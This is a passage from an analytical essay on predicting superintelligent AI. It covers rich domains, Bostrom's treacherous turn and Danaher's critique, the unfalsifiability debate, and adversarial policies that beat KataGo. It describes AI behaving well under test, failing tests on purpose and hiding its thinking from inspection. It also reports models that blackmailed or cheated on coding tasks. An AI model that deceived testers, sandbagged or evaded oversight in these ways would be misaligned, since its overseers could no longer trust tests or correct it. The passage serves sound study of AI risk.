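Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is more threatening because it covers outcomes as well as actions. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end without going through it. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether an AI's actions would lead to harm, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the procedure on itself and learn how its deliberation would end before finishing it. They conclude that no such procedure exists. They accept that this argument doesn't rule out probable predictions, since people often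 predict their own choices with fair confidence, such as that they will not have ice cream for dinner. The forecast that Deep Blue will win is one such prediction. But they object that when human survival is at stake, a probable forecast is not good enough unless someone can say how far wrong it might be, and they know of no reliable way to do that for these systems.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unpersuaded by such attempts to prove unpredictability from the theory of computation. They reply that no general method can tell which programs behave like calculators either, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

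### When the outcome is predictable

The passenger on the way to the airport knew that the friend wanted to get there, could plan a route and knew the city. Similarly, a forecaster needs to know the goal of any agent more capable than themselves and have evidence that it is competent in the domain. The domain also has to be rich enough for greater ability to make a difference.

**A known goal.** Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that nobody writes goals into modern AI systems. Developers train them, and a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its makers believe it has learned to solve labyrinths, but when they release it somewhere with red paint, it paints the ground red. To know which goal it had learned,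 its makers would already have had to predict its behaviour. If a goal is instead just a summary of what an agent tends to do, using it to predict what the agent will do looks circular.

The charge of circularity is too strong. A passenger whose friend has driven ten people to their flights can reasonably expect an eleventh success, by ordinary reasoning from past to future. The robot example shows that such reasoning fails in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the agent, and a superintelligence would meet many such circumstances.

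A forecaster who does not know an agent's final goal may still recognise steps towards it. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a huge alien machine. They could guess that its metal pipes are hard to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. But a forecaster can use this reasoning only for outcomes that would interfere with almost any goal, such as losing the power supply, and not to work out whether the aliens would mind a particular war or extinction.

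A **rich domain** is one too complicated for the agents concerned to find perfect play. *Rich domain* defines the term relative to human intelligence, in two parts. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search out all the best ones, and we cannot easily use the domain's known mechanics to put absolute limits on what can happen in it. The article arranges examples on a spectrum from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to the real world.

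Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* shows how many more options a chess player has in the real world than on the board. The player can annoy or drug the opponent, bribe the referee, or switch the pieces while the opponent is looking elsewhere. Most forecasts about chess rely on the unstated assumption that both sides only make moves on the board. Deep Blue's advantage also depended on this assumption, because anyone willing to unplug it would have beaten it.

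Richness makes an agent's actions hard to predict, but it also gives a more capable agent room to do better. Tic-tac-toe has little such room, since, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, a flawless player can only draw against anyone who has learned the game properly. Arbital counts a problem as rich only if more computing power keeps finding better solutions, so a large number of possibilities is not enough. It contrasts this with a problem whose one good solution is a peak in a flat plain. Guessing a randomly chosen twelve-digit code is a problem of this second kind. There are a trillion possibilities and no wrong guess is closer than another, so a superintelligence allowed three guesses would do no better than a child.

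Predicting that an agent will succeed requires evidence of its competence as well as a known goal and a rich domain. In 1996 Deep Blue had a known goal, and chess was as rich as it is now, but Deep Blue lost its match against Kasparov by two points. It also matters where the evidence comes from, since a friend who drives brilliantly in Lisbon may get lost in Osaka.

Surprising behaviour is poor evidence of competence, because weak agents can be surprising too. RandomBlue is one example. Arbital adds that an AI less capable than a person might be unpredictable simply because it searches options that people find hard to explore. This may explain most anecdotes about AI programs doing something unexpected.

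Results are good evidence of an agent's ability, and its moves can be too if someone can judge them. *Game Intelligence* (Seven, 2023) proposes a way to score each player from the moves, the outcome, the players' strength and a reference machine such as a chess engine. The method works well for humans because engines can evaluate their moves. A superintelligence would have no stronger engine to evaluate its moves, so people would have to judge it mainly by results, and it would have no track record on dangers that nobody had yet faced.

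### Strategies that humans would not think of

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot hold all of its options in mind, so it can do things they did not think of. By Vinge's principle, playing better than any human in a rich domain strongly implies that an agent is uncontainable. Chess is a fairly mild case because people know all the rules. They may not foresee the winning move, but they can list it among the legal moves and recognise checkmate.

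In the strong form of uncontainability, humans also do not know all the rules. *Strong uncontainability* asks how someone from the 10th century would expect a person of the 20th to cool a house. They might suggest a colder site or a stream diverted through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would not expect it to work, because they did not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. An agent is strongly uncontainable when people told its best strategies in full would still not expect them to succeed until somebody explained the missing facts.

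An agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. There is most reason to expect it where people's knowledge is patchy. Human psychology is the article's example, since it is complicated and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. History gives another reason to expect it. People in the 10th century could not have worked out the limits of what people in the 20th could do, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

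Where people understand a subject well, they can identify limits on what even a much smarter agent could achieve. Chemists know chemistry precisely enough to rule out any agent turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The article also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Their absence would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that no agent can travel faster than light.

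The argument from history shows that some of our present beliefs about what is impossible are probably false, but not which ones. A forecaster should therefore be slower to say that a superintelligence could not do something, especially where people are involved, but is not justified in assuming that any particular feat is possible.

### When to expect an agent to avoid an outcome

Under Vingean uncertainty, people should still expect a superintelligence to avoid an outcome that is bad by its own goals if it has some means of doing so and they have evidence that it is competent at problems of that kind. They do not need to know which means it will use, just as the passenger did not need to know the route.

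We can expect a smarter agent to achieve its goal without knowing how it will do so, which means a forecast of its success shouldn't be dismissed just because nobody can describe the method. But the forecast is still a matter of probability. Kasparov lost his 1997 match against Deep Blue, for example, but still scored 2.5 of the 6 points.

Intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent can avoid an outcome it foresees, or that it has the goal of avoiding it. A chess engine in a lost position may detect the checkmate many moves ahead, long before its human opponent does, but it will still be checkmated if the opponent plays correctly. If a programmer reverses the engine's goal so that it plays to lose, it will use the same foresight to get checkmated as soon as it can.

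## Arguing from solutions and dangers that humans cannot imagine

A beginner can expect Stockfish to find winning moves that the beginner cannot see, because Stockfish has won many games that way. People make the same argument about a superintelligence, which has no such record. When told that nobody knows how an AI could escape from a sealed computer, or how to cure Alzheimer's disease, they answer that a superintelligence would think of something we cannot.

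This is a fair answer to anyone who argues that something cannot be done because nobody can think of a way to do it. The American admiral William Leahy said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, points out that Leahy was no fool and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. The bomb worked by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Nothing in the study of ordinary explosives suggested that this could destroy a city, so Leahy's failure to see how the bomb could work was poor evidence that it would not.

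But his failure wasn't evidence that it would work, either; that evidence came from physicists. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they told him which materials would split and how a runaway reaction would follow, rather than asking him to trust that somebody cleverer would work out how to build a bomb.

A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the search was more likely to find it. A glance across a car park can rule out a lorry, but it is almost no evidence against a contact lens. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of having a solution, and there is a 90% chance that humans would have found a solution by now if one existed. Their failure to find one lowers the chance that it exists to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the chance to about 47%.

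A superintelligence is more likely than humans to find a solution that exists, but its intelligence has no effect on whether one exists. If it finds 95% of existing solutions, its chance of finding one is about 45% where humans have barely searched and under 9% where they have searched well.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared the appeal to dangers humans cannot imagine with a reply to the problem of evil, a classic argument against the existence of God. Its premise is that a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good logically required it. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The deer's pain does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably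 isn't, and God probably does not exist.

Sceptical theists deny that we can conclude an evil is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless. Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of, and the logical connections we know of between them, are representative of all there are. God would know the rest, and might have a reason no human could think of for allowing a deer to suffer.

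Danaher finds the same kind of argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain power over everyone else, that it might have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to take resources humans depend on. Critics reply that engineers could first test the system in a sealed, simulated environment, known as a box, and release it only after it had behaved well in many realistic trials.

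Bostrom argues that nobody can conclude that an AI is safe because it seems safe. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI with unfriendly goals that was clever enough to realise engineers were testing it would behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. He also suggests subtler deceptions. The AI might fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. It might even let its programmers shut it down, if it predicted that they would then build another AI with similar goals. Inspecting its inner workings might reveal little, because it could expect surveillance and adjust its thinking.

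Danaher thinks Bostrom intends something as strong as dismissing all evidence from testing, the way sceptical theists dismiss all evidence from suffering, though he admits this is not obvious. He reads Bostrom this way partly because Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several different safeguards and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

Critics of sceptical theism argue that it also casts doubt on other beliefs. Danaher imagines a walker in the woods who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. The walker should obviously help. But for all a sceptical theist knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. The critics conclude that the sceptical theist has no idea whether to intervene. Others argue that sceptical theists cannot tell whether God is lying to them.

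Doubts about AI would not spread as far, since belief in superintelligence does not affect how people understand everything else, but Danaher still thinks they could be paralysing. If an AI can hide its intelligence, some existing AI may already be doing so. He asks whether Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might be waiting for the right moment to act.

Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. One is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an idea because it leads to absurd beliefs. Engineers routinely judge AI systems by their past behavior, and this has worked reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can never prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. People can accept Hume's logic and still expect the sun to rise. If they should treat the treacherous turn the same way, they can keep testing AI systems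 cautiously and trusting the results, though AI might still be dangerous for other reasons.

The opposite argument accepts the treacherous turn and takes it further than Bostrom does. His scenarios may sound outlandish only because people judge them by human abilities, which may be a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's. In that case, Danaher says, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. The promised benefits would not justify continuing, because an AI that helps people now might still do more harm than good in the long run. He adds that this doubt is more reasonable about an AI than about God. If God made everything, then everything people observe is some evidence of his intentions, whereas testing an AI in a box reveals much less about its intentions.

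Danaher does not choose between the two arguments. He concludes that people who debate superintelligence have to settle their modal standard, meaning how they decide what is possible or probable for such an agent. He worries that the debate's standard is absurdly low, so that merely possible scenarios carry great weight. In a footnote, he says an infinitesimal chance of catastrophe does not deserve to be taken seriously, but a 5% or 10% chance might.

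One can accept the treacherous turn without suspecting Watson. Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety the more likely an unsafe AI would be to fail it. Suppose engineers think an AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe one always passes. If an unsafe one would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is safe to 91%. If an unsafe one would pass 99% of the time, the chance after a pass is barely over 50%. Watson could answer quiz questions but could not recognise a safety test and plan around it, so its good record was evidence of safety. The comparison with Hume fails for a similar reason, since the sun has no motive to behave differently when people are watching.

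Anyone who argues that a particular AI might make a treacherous turn should therefore have evidence that it can recognise tests and plan around them. Bostrom could reply that the AI might hide these abilities too, but it would then have to become skilled at deception before anyone caught its clumsy early attempts. That is more plausible in a takeoff lasting days than in one lasting decades. If engineers do find these abilities, they learn that the AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of friendly goals, not that its goals are unfriendly.

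### The charge of unfalsifiability

Ten years after Danaher's paper, the founders of the AI company Mechanize made a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) said that a book with that title should be full of evidence, but this one is not. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very unlike ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

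Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory whose only predictions concern superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

The observations in the book's online appendix include a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see alien drives in this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and hate.

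Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this reasoning, saying it implies that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair. People have excellent grounds for trusting their coworkers' baking because they have eaten it countless times and almost never been poisoned. There is no similar record for AI systems that could betray their users and get away with it.

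In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the theory would lead one to expect AI to plot to kill everyone, but that the millions of people who used AI every day rarely, if ever, caught it doing so. A blogger who signs as S.K. answered in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no known model could live independently of humans or take over. A model that tried would gain nothing, S.K. argued, so Yudkowsky and Soares should also expect to see no such plots. A reader of Barnett and colleagues argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many claims about AI risk are necessarily logical, so the fact that nobody has yet observed a danger does not answer an argument that a future system would be dangerous.

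Both replies are sound, but they leave Yudkowsky and Soares with less support than their conclusion needs. If weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, their good behaviour does not refute it, but the theory must then rest on argument alone. The forum reader thought concern was justified because people can devise a strategy by which an AI would deceive its trainers, and said that demonstrations in artificial settings were meant to show only that such things are plausible. That may justify concern, but Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, that it is "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, however its makers trained it.

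Barnett and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing it, noticing faults and fixing them, and they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that this works. But all of those systems were too weak to resist correction, so the method would have looked just as successful so far even if it were going to fail on stronger systems.

Observations of more capable systems could help settle the question. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages between an AI that is powerless and one that could take over the world. They compare the middle stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but could not wipe out humanity. An AI at such a stage could profit from a small betrayal, so whether it committed one would be evidence. A doctor who expects an illness to kill a patient in ten years can usually say what a blood test will show in five. Similarly,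 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, they should be able to say how such systems will behave, and so should their critics if they are right instead. S.K. thinks the leading models can probably already tell when people are testing them. If so, researchers would need tests that the models cannot recognize.

### Nielsen on the demand for a scenario

Many sceptics want a detailed, plausible account of how an AI would destroy humanity before they take the risk seriously. Nielsen thinks this demand is understandable but very hard to meet. By definition, a superintelligence would perceive possibilities that we do not, so we should expect to fail when we try to anticipate its methods.

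He describes three "persuasion paradoxes". If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. If someone makes a strong enough argument that disaster is coming, people will probably act to avert it. The most direct way to make a strong argument is to publish a convincing plan for extinction, which most people are wise enough not to do.

The first paradox, which Nielsen considers the most serious, is less of an obstacle than he suggests. A forecaster who can describe a workable route doesn't need to appeal to unimaginable methods, and sceptics can check the route using ordinary science. In Nielsen's own example, researchers accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, and others now worry that a similar change could do the same to smallpox. A virologist can assess that danger without any view about superintelligence. Forecasters appeal to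 unimaginable methods only when they add that a superintelligence would have better ones.

The other two paradoxes explain why good evidence might be missing from public debate, but they do not replace that evidence. Listeners cannot tell a forecaster who is keeping a scenario secret from one who has none.

Nielsen believes that people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He does not try to prove this, because he thinks a proper argument would have to convey an entire scientific culture. He suspects that economists are less worried than physicists and chemists because they have less feeling for how much undiscovered potential the physical world has. He may be right, but an intuition that only some experts share is weak evidence for everyone else.

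### The hopeful version

Optimists also argue from what humans cannot imagine, but they conclude that a superintelligence will find solutions rather than create dangers. Examples include Schmidt's bet that AI will solve the climate problem and the 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. Someone who rejects claims about unimaginable weapons for lack of evidence should apply the same standard to claims about unimaginable cures.

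Forethought objected the same year that some challenges cannot wait for future AI, and this applies to that post. If AI systems bind themselves early, as Kokotajlo feared, a superintelligence that later works out how to prevent it will be too late.

Scientific problems can also take a long time to solve, however intelligent the researcher. Nielsen reports the view that an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little, because science depends on facts that somebody has to observe, some of them over many years. For example, researchers must wait thirty years to learn whether a drug taken at fifty prevents dementia at eighty, unless they find a reliable earlier sign. Nielsen himself expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could collect data much faster than people do, but he thinks new ones would then appear.

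Even if a superintelligence could solve alignment, people would still have to trust its answer. A system with unfriendly goals could offer a method that looked right but served its own purposes. This matters less when people can check an answer they could not have found themselves. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a method for giving an AI good goals will still work once the AI is too powerful to correct.

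Although hopes and fears need the same kind of evidence, people can reasonably act on a fear at a lower probability. A family insures its house against a fire that will probably never happen, but the family would be foolish to stop saving for retirement because it might win the lottery. A 5% chance that an AI could defeat every safeguard may justify expensive precautions, while a 5% chance that AI will fix the climate is no reason to neglect other climate measures. Schmidt's bet needs a high probability of success because he offered it as a reason not to constrain AI.

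### Testing an appeal to the unimaginable

A useful question is whether more capable agents have a track record in the domain. Chess engines have one in chess, but their victories are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk its way past a guard.

People may also know that a solution exists before anyone can produce it. Birds showed that things heavier than air could fly long before people built aeroplanes. The same reasoning works for dangers. Nielsen notes that something like "grey goo", a runaway spread of tiny self-copying machines, has happened at least twice on Earth, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These cases show that self-copying things can transform a planet, but not that an AI could build such machines.

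The evidence on alignment is mixed. Barnett and colleagues observe that children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too, which suggests that training can instil values. S.K. replies that this kind of upbringing has worked much less reliably for extramarital sex.

Finally, whoever makes the appeal should say what observation would count against it. The table applies all three questions to some typical claims.

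| Claim | Track record in the domain | Is a solution or danger known to exist? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine will find a win that its human opponent missed | Very long | Often, as analysis after the game confirms | The engine repeatedly fails to win from winning positions |
| Superintelligence will find treatments for some untreatable diseases | Human researchers have often done this | For some diseases, since a few patients recover unaided | AI-designed drugs fail in trials as often as other drugs |
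| Superintelligence will fix the climate, so other measures can wait | None on this scale | Low-carbon power exists, but a way to replace everything else in time may not | Emissions are still rising on a date named in advance |
| Superintelligence will solve alignment for us | None with systems smarter than their checkers | Unknown | People get worse at checking AI systems' work as the systems improve |
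| A superintelligence could get past any safeguard | People have defeated many safeguards, but not all | For many particular safeguards | Some safeguard holds against a series of ever more capable attackers |

A claim can still be credible when one of these questions has a poor answer. The Wright brothers had no track record in powered flight, but they had seen birds fly, and a crash would have counted against their design. If none of the questions has a good answer, the only support for the claim is that nobody has ruled it out.

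Several of the claims in the table would be easier to defend in a weaker form. For example, burglars and hackers provide plenty of evidence that a superintelligence could get past some safeguards, but a forecaster who claims it could get past any safeguard would have to show that this holds even for safeguards nobody has designed yet.

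## Whether a smarter agent sees everything a weaker one sees

To argue that a superintelligence would avoid a danger people already know about, one only has to assume that a more intelligent agent sees whatever a less intelligent one sees. This is true by definition of an agent that beats every human on every problem. But people usually know only how well a capable agent does on average, and an agent can do very well on average while failing at some things that a weaker agent gets right.

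### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky made the assumption more precise in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. He calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict.

An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you could work out that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could presumably follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

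An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if its strategy gets it at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky imagines an AI of this kind that wants only to make paperclips. Suppose somebody predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and you can see another plan that would make more paperclips. That is a reason to doubt the prediction. If the AI does follow the first plan, then probably either that plan is better than you thought or yours is worse.

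Yudkowsky mainly compares an efficient agent to the market in heavily traded shares. Share prices are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies over the next month. Most people are rightly suspicious of anyone who claims they can, and Yudkowsky thinks we should be at least as suspicious of anyone who claims to foresee an efficient agent's mistakes.

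Yudkowsky points out several limits to the comparison. Market prices are estimates rather than plans, so they illustrate only the epistemic kind of efficiency. Nobody can have the stock market design a nuclear power station and trust that no engineer could improve the design. Companies do make plans, but often bad ones. When a company dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years, its share price commonly jumps. The investors could see the error but had no way to profit from correcting it, so it persisted. An AI's beliefs likewise do not automatically improve when an outsider spots a mistake in them.

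Yudkowsky knows of no instrumentally efficient agents outside very limited domains. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find a better move by looking at the board. He does not think it is efficient relative to all humans, since a grandmaster with hours to think might occasionally find a better move.

An efficient agent can be wrong when a person is right, because efficiency rules out only mistakes that people can predict reliably. Some investors sell their shares before every stock market crash, but the market is still efficient relative to them if they could not repeat that success. Similarly, an efficient agent might miss a danger that one person in a million foresaw on a hunch.

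If a superintelligence is efficient relative to humanity in every domain, the argument from obvious danger is strong. According to Arbital, such an agent could anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. One reader tried to prove that every superintelligence would be efficient, because it is by definition better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors. If people could predict one of its errors, it could too, and would correct it. The proof works only under the strict definition of superintelligence, because an agent that was better than people at predicting its errors on average might still miss one they had noticed.

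Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. He also complained that Yudkowsky switched between extremely powerful agents and intermediate ones that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. One reply defended efficiency as extremely plausible "given enough raw cognitive power", but conceded that people often assume it when a weaker assumption would do. Christiano's intermediate agents are the ones people will meet during takeoff, and nobody can assume they are efficient in every domain.

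### Better on average and better on every problem

Suppose that agent A solves 95 of 100 problems and agent B solves 60. A is the better problem solver, but we can't tell from these totals how B does on the 5 problems that A fails. B might solve none of them or all of them.

If B's success on a problem is independent of A's, B solves an average of 60% of the problems A fails, or 3 problems. The chance that B solves at least one of these is about 99%. The table shows the average number of problems of each kind in this case.

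| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 57 | 38 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 2 |

In practice, the same problems are often hard for everyone. If a mathematics professor can't answer a question, her students usually can't either, so they will solve fewer of the problems she fails than the table implies. Agents that work in different ways are less likely to fail on the same problems. For example, a pocket calculator can do almost nothing that the professor can, but it doesn't make the carrying errors she sometimes makes in arithmetic.

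Even if the smarter agent, A, improves until it solves 99 problems out of 100, the weaker agent, B, may solve the one A fails. A's score therefore isn't enough to conclude that A sees everything B sees. We would also need to know that B fails every problem A fails.

Computers have solved some board games exactly, so researchers can measure how far strong play is from perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a test in which Romein and Bal compared the two top programs for Awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a board, with a database of perfect play. One program chose a correct move only 82% of the time and the other 87%, though people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

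*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses Zhou and Riis's argument that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming experts. They focus especially on impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. The best move in these games can depend on a pattern that is hard to learn from self-play. One example is Nim, where players take objects from heaps. A person who has learned a short arithmetic rule can play Nim perfectly without being good at games in general.

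### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for failures of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluation of each position with a search through possible future moves.

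Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo's network would do in any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, so training rewarded it for exploiting KataGo rather than imitating good play.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These wins were close to a technicality, because the adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

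They then trained another adversary against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions for each move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour a move on expensive home equipment, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

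The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. The amateurs avoid a trap that KataGo falls into, although KataGo would easily beat any of them in an ordinary game.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

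But people needed an adversary's help to find this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before. In Yudkowsky's terms, KataGo would have looked efficient relative to almost everyone until people learned from the adversary how to predict its mistakes. Ring-shaped groups are also rare in normal play, so the weakness matters little unless an opponent sets out to exploit it. The evidence is therefore most relevant to a superintelligence with capable rivals, and less relevant to one whose dangers come from accidents.

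### Attempts to remove the weakness

David Wu, who created KataGo, added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training in December 2022. At first, about one in 1,250 of its practice games started from such a position. The adversary gradually stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They wanted a program that no opponent could trick into a losing blunder a human would avoid. Go seemed a good place to try because the programs play far better than people, a player has few ways to interfere with an opponent, and the weakness was simple enough to explain to beginners.

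All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries, as the table shows.

| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions with rings (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions added (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
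| The same nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games had found a new trick unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, another adversary used a new kind of ring to beat the same version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536.

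In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo to beat an adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had met, but the next one could still beat it. The adversaries changed details such as the size and position of the ring. These changes barely matter to a person, but what KataGo had learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to another. Still, the training had some effect. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

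The third defence was to use a different type of network. KataGo's type processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program with a transformer, a type of network without this restriction, but it had the same weakness. They suspect that learning through self-play is the cause, though the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. Another team's hybrid of the two network types did better on rings but was still vulnerable.

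A robust Go program may still be possible. The defences usually made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues suggest others they did not try, such as training against a large and varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while somebody attacks it.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he calls the basic research problem "still unsolved". A few failures remain because ring-shaped groups can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. He notes that these groups also confuse people at first, but people usually understand the idea soon after someone explains it.

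### Uneven ability in general models

General AI models have also failed at things people can do, so such failures aren't limited to narrow systems like Go programs. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures.

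Some of the models that did badly were extremely capable elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, yet it scored 7.8% on the standard version of the test.

Much of the trouble came from memory. A model plays the games through a harness, software that passes its moves to the game and controls what information it keeps from one move to the next. OpenAI tripled Sol's score by keeping its earlier reasoning available and condensing the record when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

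By September the gap had mostly closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as preserving the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels.

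The newest results are from December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with a provider adapter. The winner of that year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an entry that can run offline.

These figures show that a model can surpass nearly everyone at mathematics while failing at games that ordinary people solve. Such a gap can also disappear quickly, since the 0.50% score was surpassed within six months.

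The early scores matter even though poor memory caused many of the failures. An agent acting in the world depends on its memory and software as well as its reasoning, and a danger it has forgotten can harm it as easily as one it never understood. Developers knew about this gap because the benchmark measured it, but they have no such prompt to fix a weakness that nobody has tested for. ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, so a perfect score is weak evidence that no gaps remain elsewhere.

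### An agent that can read the warnings

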